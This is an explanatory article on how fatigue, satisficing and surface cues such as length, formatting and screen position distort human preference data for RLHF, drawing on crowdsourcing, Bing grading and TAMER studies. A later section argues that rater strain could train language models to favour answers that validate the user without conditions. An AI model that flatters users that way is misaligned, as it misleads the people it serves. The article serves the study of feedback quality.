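# Rater fatigue, satisficing and surface-cue judgments in human feedback pipelines

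## Human judgments as training data, and who studied the people giving them

Rater fatigue, satisficing and surface-cue judgment can make human judgments less accurate as training data for AI systems. Raters are people who judge items or model outputs to help train or evaluate a system. They say whether a photograph shows a tree, grade websites, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Some judge thousands of items. They tire, they save effort, and they may rely on what they can see at a glance when checking would take a long time.

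### From one choice to a trained model

Much of the way chatbots answer comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

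In an invented example, a prompt asks when the Suez Canal opened. Answer A runs to five paragraphs, with a bold heading and a list of engineers, and gives the year as 1859, when digging began. Answer B is one sentence with the right year, 1869. A rater reads both and judges which is better. This judgment between two responses to the same prompt is called a preference comparison, and it records very little of what the rater was thinking. Some early interfaces let raters show how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers still reduced the rating to A or B before training.

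The model that developers fit to these choices is the reward model. It gives any response a numerical score. Since the raters never supplied scores, only choices, the fitting needs a rule that connects the two, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one.

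In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers. If raters tended to prefer long answers, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the language model.

In an influential early version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips rather than text. The clips were one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. When fitting the model to these judgments, the researchers assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is obviously better.

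Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to build InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test and had them rank several outputs for each prompt. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Raters then preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and themselves, so the reading habits of 40 people had a large influence on the model.

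AI systems now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert reports that these synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Two traditions of research on raters

Research on interactive machine learning also studied the users who trained the systems. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) describe systems that update immediately after a person's input, in small steps and one aspect at a time, so that the person can see the result and adapt the next input. Their standard example is Crayons, a 2003 program by Fails and Olsen. A user paints a few strokes on an image to mark foreground and background, the program returns a full division of the image, and the user paints again where the division is wrong, so each correction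 depends on the program's previous output. Students who used a music program called Wekinator to train their own gesture-controlled instruments learned to give cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to fit what the program could do. Amershi and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot study such a system separately from its users. TAMER, a framework in which a person trains an agent by rewarding its behavior, belongs to this line of work, and Christiano and colleagues cite it as a forerunner.

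Crowdsourcing researchers started with a different worry, whether strangers on the internet had done the job. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which a requester posts tasks on a platform and a crowd of people with unknown skills and motives completes them. Much of this work consists of microtasks, small paid units that usually take seconds or minutes. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform researchers used most, the requester states the payment in advance, can exclude workers whose past approval rate is below, say, 97%, and pays after approving the work. Daniel and colleagues found 257 relevant papers on quality from 2009 onwards, and accuracy was the attribute they studied most.

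Vaughan (2018) writes in *Making Better Use of the Crowd* that crowd labels contain errors because people are imperfect and may lack the motivation to try hard. One type of remedy is to collect several labels per item and combine them. Another is to design payments that reward effort. Vaughan wrote the survey partly to introduce machine-learning researchers to the large literature on how crowd workers behave, much of it from outside their field.

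RLHF for language models grew after 2020. It shares the paid rater with crowdsourcing, but the work itself is different.

| | Interactive machine learning | Crowdsourced microtasks | Preference comparisons for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person gets | A system that does what they want | A small sum per task, announced beforehand | Pay for contract work, often through a data vendor |
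| Size of one item | A brushstroke, a click, a single reward | An image, a website, a sentence | A prompt and two or more whole answers |
| Is there a right answer? | The user decides, and may revise it | Usually; most methods presuppose one | Often not; one answer is merely better than another |
| Does the person see the effect? | Within moments | Rarely | Rarely; developers train on batches that arrive weekly |

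These differences limit how far a finding from one column applies to another. A Crayons user who gets careless sees a botched image seconds later and has a reason to fix it, but a paid rater gets no such signal. A crowdsourcing requester can compensate by slipping in items with known answers, though this works less well for preference comparisons. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and sometimes both are right or both are wrong. A developer can still identify a bad choice in easy cases like the canal, but this is much harder with two decent replies to a request for advice.

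### Fatigue, satisficing and surface cues

Fatigue here means a change in a rater's judgments caused by the time or number of items already worked, with the items themselves unchanged. It appears in the data as drift over a session. Raters judge the same kind of pair differently in the third hour than in the first ten minutes, perhaps with more errors or a growing preference for one side of the screen. To detect this, an analyst needs to know when each rater started and what came before each item. The order of items also has to be random, because a batch that happens to get harder towards the end would produce the same pattern.

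RLHF datasets rarely record enough to check whether fatigue affected raters' judgments. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) observe that timestamps are often available, but time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing. They propose a hypothesis and a plan for an audit but do not measure an effect. Lambert lists how repetitive labeling shifts a person's preferences as an open question.

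Satisficing is giving an answer that is good enough to be accepted instead of the best answer one could give with full effort. The psychologist Jon Krosnick built a theory of survey answers around it. A rater who satisfices from the start shows no drift, but signs of low effort appear throughout, such as answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the text, the same option chosen repeatedly, or contradictory judgments of the same item. Fatigue and satisficing can also occur together, since a tired person has more reason to save effort.

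Raters may contradict themselves for reasons other than carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Carelessness could explain this, but the researchers think the greeting gave the rater nothing to have a preference about. They also found that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so inattention is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it may well account for individual cases.

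A surface cue is a feature that a rater sees without checking the content, such as length, formatting, a confident tone or position on the screen. When raters rely on such cues, an analyst can predict their choices from visible features alone, even between answers of equal quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, argue that raters look for shortcuts and so tend to judge by properties like fluency more than by factual accuracy, which takes work to check. Their raters agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64), such as a wrong date, which a rater may have to look up.

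### A formula for attention and cues

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for any of this. It computes the probability that one answer is preferred to another from their two scores alone, regardless of who is judging or when. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the model. Every answer has a fixed true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between a rater's two biases follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centered on zero. The last assumption implies that raters err in both directions equally often, so a cue that pulls most of them the same way violates it.

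One simple extension gives the cue a term of its own:

P(A chosen) = σ(a·dq + b·ds)

The quality difference dq is the quality of A minus the quality of B, and ds is the same difference for the cue, which here is length. The number a measures the rater's attention to quality, and b measures how strongly the cue influences the rater. When a = 1 and b = 0, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with quality as the score.

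In the canal example, A is worse (dq = −1) but longer (ds = +1). With b = 0.5, the sum for an attentive rater (a = 1) is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and A wins 38% of the time. At a = 0.3, the sum is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and A wins 55% of the time. The effect of length is the same in both cases, but the second rater attends less to quality. A becomes more likely to win than lose once a falls below 0.5.

With the cue removed (b = 0), the two figures become 27% and 43%. Inattention alone moves the chance of a wrong choice towards 50% but never above it, so extra raters help. The majority vote of 101 inattentive raters would be wrong only about one time in fifteen. With the cue restored, the same vote is wrong about 84% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the general point that random variation in raters' states around a stable preference averages out as data accumulate,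 but a persistent shift in one direction does not.

In the formula, fatigue appears as a value of a that falls during the session (or a value of b that rises), satisficing as a value of a that is low from the first item, and reliance on surface cues as a value of b above zero.

Both terms have precedents. Sun and colleagues use a parameter like a for rater ability, where 0 means random choice and very large values mean perfect choice. In their model, accuracy depends only on the product of ability and the spread in quality between answers. When both answers come from the same language model, raters get about 67% of pairs right at one value of that product and 84% when its square is ten times larger, whether the raters are better or the answers differ more. An inattentive rater can therefore be indistinguishable from an attentive one comparing answers of similar quality. *Efficient Bayesian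 Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes models that estimate a separate reliability for every rater. The b term is a regression on differences in features, which Sun and colleagues trace to Springall's work in 1973.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a related version of the formula to about 137,000 votes from a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Their equation has a constant for each language model and a term for each difference in presentation, such as bold text, lists and length. They warn that their estimates are associations, and that a longer answer may also be more complete. Their equation also differs from the formula above in that its constants measure each language model's overall quality, while dq concerns the two answers on the screen. If a model's longer answers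 are also its better ones, the length term will include the effect of their quality.

The formula is an illustration with values (1, 0.3 and 0.5) picked for easy arithmetic, not a model fitted to raters. It also leaves out raters' occasional random clicks, for which Christiano and colleagues made their 10% allowance. Estimating a and b for real people would require a measure of quality independent of their choices.

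## How labels shift with time on task, order and screen position

Image labels are easy to check independently of the labeler, because other people can look at the picture. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) used such checks to follow workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for months and found that their accuracy barely changed. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) studied people who grade search results for Microsoft's Bing and found that their grades shifted with the length of the session, the hour, the weekday, the previous items and the side of the screen. The first result suggests that fatigue hardly matters and the second that it does, but both are probably right, because the first study measured accuracy and the second measured changes in the grades.

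### Months of image labeling

Hata and colleagues followed workers who were building Visual Genome, a large collection of labeled images. Some wrote short descriptions of parts of a picture, some wrote questions and answers about it, and some voted on whether another worker's question and answer fitted it. Each task took three or four minutes, and the pay was about $6 an hour. The busiest fifth of workers did about 90% of the work. The analysis covers those who completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, which takes five to seven hours: 657 describers, 128 question writers and 177 voters. The median describer in this group worked for 23 hours in total.

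A description counted as accurate if most of the workers who checked it thought it was true. The researchers compared 1,000 of these majority verdicts with their own and agreed with 98.2%. New votes on 15,000 items six months later gave the same verdict 99.3% of the time.

Between the start and end of a worker's time on the task, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions, but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for votes. The drop for descriptions looks larger as an increase in errors, from 2.1% to 3.4%. But the describers' starting accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points, and the researchers treat the drop as insignificant.

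Speed and variety did change. Voters became about 25% faster, going from 4.5 seconds per vote to under 3.4, along a curve typical of practice. Writers repeated themselves slightly more. The share of distinct two-word sequences in consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. About 7% of describers and 2% of question writers relied on stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. Because those phrases were true, they didn't lower measured accuracy, which can therefore stay flat while effort declines.

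Perhaps workers stay steady because they have figured out how good they need to be to get paid. To test this, Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to four versions of a voting task. Each task contained three gold questions, items whose answers the researchers already knew. In two versions a worker had to get 96% of the last 30 gold questions right to be sure of acceptance, and in the other two only 70%. Some workers could see their current score and the threshold, while others learned only whether their work had passed. Their average scores on the gold questions were:

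| Required score | Score and threshold visible | Only acceptance or rejection visible |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Workers who knew they needed only 70% still averaged about 94%. The threshold did affect who kept working. Of the 267 workers who completed tasks under the visible 96% threshold, 200 stopped once their score fell below it. Under the visible 70% threshold, almost everyone continued after their score dipped, and many got back above 96%.

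The gold questions were very easy, though. One paired the phrase "A very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress. A worker could put less effort into the harder items and still pass nearly all of these. The experiment is good evidence that workers stayed attentive enough to catch obvious mismatches, but it provides little evidence about smaller drops in effort.

The accuracy of steady workers is also predictable. For question writers who had completed at least 200 tasks, the researchers tried to predict accuracy over the last tenth of their work. Guessing the group average for everyone gave an average error of 6.9 percentage points. Using each worker's own average on the first five tasks, about 20 minutes of work, reduced the error to 3.4 points. A learning curve fitted to the first 200 tasks reduced it to 1.4 points, but that understates the error, because for anyone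 who stopped soon after the 200th task, some of the tasks being predicted were also used to fit the curve. The five-task result doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that lasting differences between people were larger than the changes within one person.

### Hours of grading at Bing

Raters at Bing judged how good a result each web page was for a given query, considering its authority, topic and recency. They chose one of five labels from "bad" to "perfect", which Thomas and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 100. These labels have no answer key, but they can be checked for drift over time. Bing's system handed out pages in random order, so a rater's average score should have been about the same in the third hour as in the first.

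Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour within a session, which the researchers defined as a run of labels with no break longer than an hour. The gap between successive scores shrank by 0.016 points with each label, and each label took 0.16 seconds less than the one before. If these trends are linear, a rater's hundredth label takes about 16 seconds less than the first, and its score is a little over a point higher.

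Thomas and colleagues think the most likely cause is mental fatigue. Checking whether a page shows expertise or suits the searcher's location takes effort, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume that the page is adequate. The scores converged as the raters sped up, which is stronger evidence of fatigue than the speed alone, since the Visual Genome voters also sped up and stayed just as accurate. But the researchers note that the button layout may have made good labels easier to click. They also had no measure of accuracy within a session, so they could not tell whether the later labels were worse.

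The trend also depended on the time of day. Scores rose during daytime sessions, most steeply at the start and end of the working day, and fell during late-night sessions. If tiredness simply made people more generous, scores should have risen at night too. The researchers suggest that fatigue may be combining with other effects of the time of day.

The drift in a rater's labels over an hour is small compared with the differences between raters. After adjusting for the number of labels already given in a session, individual raters' baselines ranged from 7 to 79 points, with the middle half falling within a 13-point range. Bing had trained and tested these raters, audited their work and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among less-trained workers who earn more by working faster.

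The hour of the day mattered more than the length of the session. Average scores by hour ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it, and were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. in the rater's own time zone. Averages by day of the week ranged from 1.02 below to 1.22 above, and the pattern varied by country. Raters in the United States were more generous at weekends, while raters in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays. The statistical model controlled for rater identity, so these differences do not arise merely because different people work at night. Mood is one possible cause, but the data contain no measure of it.

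Swings of this size can distort an evaluation, because two versions of a search engine usually differ by at most a few points. Grading the old version's pages before dawn and the new version's at lunchtime could hide a real improvement or show a false one. In April 2021, a Bing metric that normally moved by about 0.1 points a day dropped by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The team traced the drop to raters in a small number of countries, and it disappeared when they collected new labels. The drop coincided with the start of a major religious festival, which may have left raters tired or hungry, but nobody interviewed them to confirm this.

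### The pull of earlier items

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier judgment or value on later ones. In Bing labeling sessions that began with the label "perfect", later "perfect" labels were 47% more common than usual. Sessions that began with "bad" had 9% more "bad" labels afterwards and 14% fewer "perfect" ones. Of the five labels, only "fair" did not become more common after appearing first.

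These correlations do not prove anchoring by themselves, because a generous rater will tend to give high labels throughout a session even if the first label has no influence on the rest. Better evidence is that the effect faded. The second label in a session matched the first most often, and the match rate fell with each later label until it leveled off some time after the tenth. A fixed habit of generosity would produce the same match rate throughout.

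Familiarity with a website had a separate effect. Scores rose by half a point with each additional page a rater saw from the same site, so the fifth page scored about two points higher than the first. Websites appeared in roughly random order, and there is no reason to think the later pages were better.

Earlier studies had found order effects among the raters of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, who judge whether documents are relevant to a search topic. According to Thomas and colleagues, Carterette and Soboroff found that labeling one document relevant raised the chance of the same label for the next by a relative 22%. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) tested consistency objectively by using the many near-identical documents in TREC's collections, such as repeated newswire stories and copied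 web pages. A careful rater should label both copies the same way. Among pairs with at least one copy labeled relevant, raters contradicted themselves in 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the collection and the scale.

Contradictory labels were more common when raters judged more documents between the two copies. In one web collection, copies with matching labels were on average 131 documents apart, and copies with contradictory labels were 213 apart. The difference was statistically significant in three of the five groups of collections. Raters may have forgotten their criteria, or the criteria may have shifted. Similar documents in between seemed to serve as reminders, since pairs with more of them were more likely to get matching labels.

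Scholer and colleagues also found that raters tended to repeat their previous label, which they call inertia. In the same web collection, 42% of documents that followed a relevant one were labeled relevant, against 20% overall. Relevant documents may sit near each other in the collection, so the researchers examined the copies that had received contradictory labels, where the content could not explain the change. A change to "relevant" on the second copy was more likely when the rater had just labeled another document relevant (8.0%, against 3.0% overall).

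Other experiments found the opposite effect. Thomas and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Falk Scholer and others controlled the quality of the first twenty documents. Raters who started with poor documents labeled the following ones about 0.3 points higher on a four-point scale than raters who started with good ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) attributes this to a threshold that raters set from what they have already seen. Similarly, one of the raters for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores.

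Thomas and colleagues suggest that both directions could occur if raters judge each item by how it differs from an earlier one. Small or hard-to-see differences would leave the new score close to the old one, and obvious differences would move it further away. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments also differed in length, topic and scale, and none directly compared obvious with subtle differences.

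### Left, right and task switching

Bing also shows raters two results pages for the same query side by side and asks which they prefer. In one test, 1,000 untrained raters compared two pages that differed only in background color. One was white and the other a neon green that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, but only 21% did when it was on the right.

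The preference for the left was much weaker among experienced raters. In more than 50,000 judgments of about 5,000 pairs, with each page shown equally often on each side, showing a page on the left raised preference for it by about 2%. The effect hardly matters when one page is clearly better, but it can matter when developers are testing a small change.

Thomas and colleagues also examined over 300 million microtasks of all kinds on Bing's platform to see how often raters switched between jobs. On a given day, 28% of raters stuck to one kind of job. Each additional kind was associated with 0.3 percentage points lower accuracy on gold questions. The direction of causation is unclear. Inattentive raters may switch more often, and raters who are doing badly at one job may move to another to avoid being blocked.

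### How accuracy can hold steady while scores drift

A small shift in a rater's standards can change the label of a web page on the border between "fair" and "good", but it will not change the answer to a factual question such as whether a zebra in a photograph has stripes. Among the TREC duplicates, 82% and 72% of contradictions in the two web collections with three levels of relevance were at one such border, between "not relevant" and "partially relevant".

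Hata and colleagues measured accuracy, while the session analysis at Bing measured the level and spread of scores. If a rater adds one point to every page in the third hour, the scores drift but the ranking of those pages stays the same. Someone describing images for Visual Genome could put in less thought and stay accurate by writing safer sentences.

The two groups also measured time differently. Hata and colleagues plotted accuracy against the percentage of a worker's total tasks completed. For a typical describer, those tasks took 23 hours, often spread over weeks. Any point on that curve combines workers who had just started a session with workers about to end one. A worker who got worse every afternoon and recovered overnight would contribute a nearly flat line. The months of data are therefore good evidence against a lasting decline, but much weaker evidence against fatigue within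 a session.

Workers on Mechanical Turk can stop whenever they like, and Hata and colleagues think many stop when they feel tired. Workers who found the tasks too tedious or did them badly may also have left before reaching 100. In the threshold experiment, fewer than 10% of workers remained by the 50th task. So the accuracy of people who choose to continue may not predict the accuracy of people who have a quota to fill.

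An average can also hide sharp changes in a few people. For the image dataset CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowd workers each labeled 200 small pictures in a row, with an overall accuracy of 94.9%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one worker who was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. That worker failed four of ten attention checks, while two others, whose accuracy changed more gradually, passed theirs. The researchers chose these three because their accuracy drifted, so the cases don't show how common such changes are.

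One disagreement remains unresolved because the analysis of the Visual Genome workers covers their whole working lifetimes. If Thomas and colleagues are right that less-trained pieceworkers should drift more than Bing's hourly staff, the Visual Genome workers should drift within sessions. Splitting the same data by session and measuring accuracy would be a fairer test of both views.

### What carries over to preference comparisons

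Suppose a rater's impression of an answer depends on its quality q, on how well the rater can tell good from bad at time t, written k(t), and on the rater's general leniency at that moment, L(t):

impression of A = k(t)·q(A) + L(t)

impression of B = k(t)·q(B) + L(t)

difference = k(t)·(q(A) − q(B))

Leniency doesn't affect the choice between two answers, because it raises both scores equally. At the rate observed at Bing, three hours would add about 3.3 points to each. The factor k(t) does not cancel, and it has the same role as the attention parameter a in the formula for attention and cues.

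The shrinking spread of scores at Bing could mean that k is falling because raters have stopped checking, in which case their comparisons will get worse too. But raters may instead be using only the middle of the scale while still seeing which of two pages is better. The faster labels make the first explanation more plausible, but only a test with comparisons of known quality could confirm it.

The same reasoning gives a rough forecast for the other effects. Thomas and colleagues measured the preference for the left on pairs, but the rest of the forecast is deduced from how comparisons work.

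| Effect in relevance labels | Expected effect on a choice between two answers |
|---|---|
| Scores rise during a session | Cancels |
| Scores vary with the hour and weekday | Cancels, unless attention varies too |
| Scores move closer together | Weakens the choice if the rater is checking less |
| Earlier labels pull later scores | Largely cancels if both answers shift equally; a habit of repeating the last side adds noise |
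| Familiar sources score higher | Remains if the rater recognizes one language model's style and not the other's |
| The left side attracts more choices | Remains in each choice, but largely balances out if sides are random |

The green results page shows how the last row works. Treat the 1,000 raters as a single rater who must choose one page, and let the cue be +1 when the green page is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The two percentages then give two equations:

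a·dq + b = ln(0.32 / 0.68) = −0.75

a·dq − b = ln(0.21 / 0.79) = −1.32

Solving them gives a·dq = −1.04 for the green page's lower quality and b = 0.29 for raters' bias toward the left side. Without that bias, 26.1% of raters would choose the green page. When half the raters see it on each side, the average is 26.5%, so randomizing the sides removes almost all of the distortion. If a developer always put the new model's answer on the left, the same bias would give it 57% of the choices against an equally good answer.

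Position, like length in the canal example, matters more as attention falls. If the raters paid half as much attention to quality and their bias toward the left stayed the same, the green page would win 44% of the time on the left and 31% on the right. Randomizing sides would still balance out the position bias, but the green page's average win rate would rise to about 38%, and a reward model fitted to these choices would underestimate how much worse the green page is.

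Some raters of language-model answers show little sign of a position preference. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), researchers secretly repeated 10% of comparisons with the two answers swapped. Human raters kept the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, and neither position had a clear advantage overall. The strong effect at Bing came from novices looking at whole results pages, so trained raters reading text may not show an effect of the same size.

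A rater's leniency cancels out only when the same rater judges both answers at about the same time. It still affects labels if raters score answers one by one on different days, or if they must decide whether an answer is acceptable at all. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives a small example in which two people marked uses of a rhetorical device as annoying or not. For items from 2026 papers, one rater's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because items came in random order, the shift should have affected all groups of items alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than the absolute rates.

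Systematic rater errors can distort even comparisons between systems. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, found that when some raters made large, systematic errors, average scores held up but the ranking of search systems could change considerably. Scholer and colleagues split TREC judgments into early and late halves and found that the two halves ranked systems differently. In most collections, the rankings differed more than they did with random splits. In one year, only three systems were in the top ten on both halves. Drifting standards may be part of the cause, but some collections were also sorted by source, with Associated Press stories early and *Los Angeles Times* stories late, so differences between the sources may also have contributed.

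### Few measurements on raters of language models

Few published studies have tried to measure how people's comparisons of language-model answers change within a session. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) is one. Its raters compared answers side by side over long sessions, and each rater used a choice between two options, a five-point scale or a method based on fuzzy sets. Quality reportedly deteriorated less with the fuzzy-set method than with the two-option choice. But each method had only five raters, so one or two unusual people could account for the difference.

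In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of model answers after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. This inconsistency between sessions doesn't show that anyone got tired, but it makes fatigue harder to measure. If raters reverse or abandon about a third of their choices anyway, an analyst needs many repeated items to detect a few extra reversals in the third hour. The figure is much lower than the 90% in *PARIKSHA*, perhaps because the *PARIKSHA* raters had clearer differences to judge or remembered some of the repeated pairs.

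*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports evidence that labeling changes over a longer job, though its three raters labeled the sentiment of texts rather than model answers. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. For two of the raters, runs of five or more became more common from the fifth batch, around when agreement fell most steeply. The longer runs suggest that the raters were labeling with less thought, but a batch with more texts of one sentiment would also produce longer runs.

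Simulations that assume a fatigue effect can't establish its size in people. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) tested a system that assigns items to raters according to their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and found that it reduced errors. But the raters were simulated, and Mortágua chose how much worse fatigue made them, either 2% or 4%. The result shows how such a system might use a fatigue effect whose size is already known.

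Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained psychological strain, as distinct from tiredness, may lead raters to prefer answers that acknowledge emotion at once, validate the user without conditions and delay practical advice. Unlike general leniency, this preference would not cancel out when raters compare answers, because it would favor one kind of answer over another. The strain could come from distressing prompts within the preference work, or from safety labeling that the same people do for the same vendor. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and the researchers acknowledge that little direct evidence exists from preference ranking.

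Their arithmetic, which uses illustrative shares and shifts, shows how training could amplify a small change in raters' choices. Suppose 20% of judgments come from raters in the altered state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits these choices exactly gives it an extra 0.12 points. Training then multiplies the odds of the validating answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. At λ = 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of about 3.3.

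Shared working conditions would make the problem harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Any estimate of the shift is then much less certain, although the shift's expected size stays the same.

In the first part of the proposed audit, an analyst would look for drift within sessions, using records that identify individual raters, and check whether it follows recent exposure to distressing prompts, after allowing for changes in topic, rating rules and language model. A lack of drift would count against the hypothesis. In the second part, which requires only public models, the analyst would give 200 prompts, on subjects from grief and loneliness to neutral facts, to three versions of one model from successive stages of training, and measure how quickly and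 how strongly each answer validates the user.

The second part tests the measuring instrument. Differences between the versions could come from the training data or the training method, and GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one stage. The prediction closest to fatigue is that raters increasingly prefer validating answers as their cumulative exposure to distressing content grows. Testing it requires rater-level records that companies keep private.

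## Why people teaching a learning agent reduce their feedback

People who train an agent, a program that chooses actions in a game or other task, often give it plenty of feedback at first and little afterwards. Fatigue may be one reason, but trainers also have less to correct as the agent learns. They may think it has learned all it can, or get annoyed with it. Unlike paid raters with a quota, they can usually stop giving feedback.

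### How TAMER learns from key presses

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In their Tetris version, the trainer watches the agent place a falling piece, then presses one key to reward the placement or another to punish it. The program describes each placement by a list of numbers f, such as how many holes it leaves in the stack. It predicts the trainer's feedback by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results, and after each piece of feedback it corrects the weights w by a small step α:

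prediction = w · f

new w = w + α · (feedback − prediction) · f

Before each move, the program predicts the feedback for every possible placement and picks the one with the highest prediction.

Suppose, to simplify, that the program counts only new holes and starts with a weight of 0. The agent leaves one hole, and the trainer punishes it with feedback of −1. With α = 0.1, the weight becomes 0.1 × (−1 − 0) × 1 = −0.1. For the next piece, the predicted feedback is −0.2 for a placement that leaves two holes and 0 for one that leaves none, so the agent chooses the second.

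If the trainer presses nothing, the program skips the update. Knox and Stone chose this rule because a silent trainer may be distracted, or satisfied and finished. If silence counted as a feedback of zero, the weight would move from −0.1 back to −0.09 the next time the program made a hole and wasn't punished, and the program would slowly unlearn the lesson after the trainer left the room. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a later version that did update on silent steps.

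The method trains agents quickly. Nine people used it to train Tetris agents, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 rows on average. Four programs that learned without a human teacher cleared five or fewer rows by then, though some eventually played far better.

### Satisfied, mistaken or annoyed

Most of the nine trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the instructions on Knox and Stone's supplemental site (2009) told trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training.

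*Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern in a much larger group, 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum who trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Feedback rose early in training and then dropped sharply, which the researchers describe as typical of TAMER experiments. But their averages don't show how much of the drop came from visitors who quit and how much from visitors who stayed and gave feedback less often.

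Trainers can also stop too early because they misjudge what the learner knows. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, asked 24 people to teach the humanoid robot Simon simple concepts with paper shapes, such as a "house" made of a pink triangle above a square. In one session the robot only listened, and people overestimated how well it had learned. Only six of the 24 taught the concept exactly in that session. In the other three sessions the robot asked about particular combinations of shapes, either after every example, only when it had reason to, or only when the teacher invited questions. People then underestimated the robot and kept teaching after it had learned the concept.

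The constant questions annoyed some of the teachers, who felt bombarded or sidelined. Amershi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people aren't "oracles" who will answer a computer's questions indefinitely. They quote participants who said they "turn their brain off" or lost track of what they were teaching.

The ratings were more favorable than these comments. On average, people rated the session with constant questions the easiest of the four, and one participant liked it because it required no thought. People also answered a larger share of the robot's questions in that session than in the other two with questions. They rated all three sessions with questions more enjoyable than the silent one. However, everyone taught the silent robot first and each session used a different concept, so practice or an easier concept may have influenced the ratings. The experiment shows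 that people can keep answering while they think less, but it did not measure how common this was.

### Does knowing that you are teaching reduce feedback?

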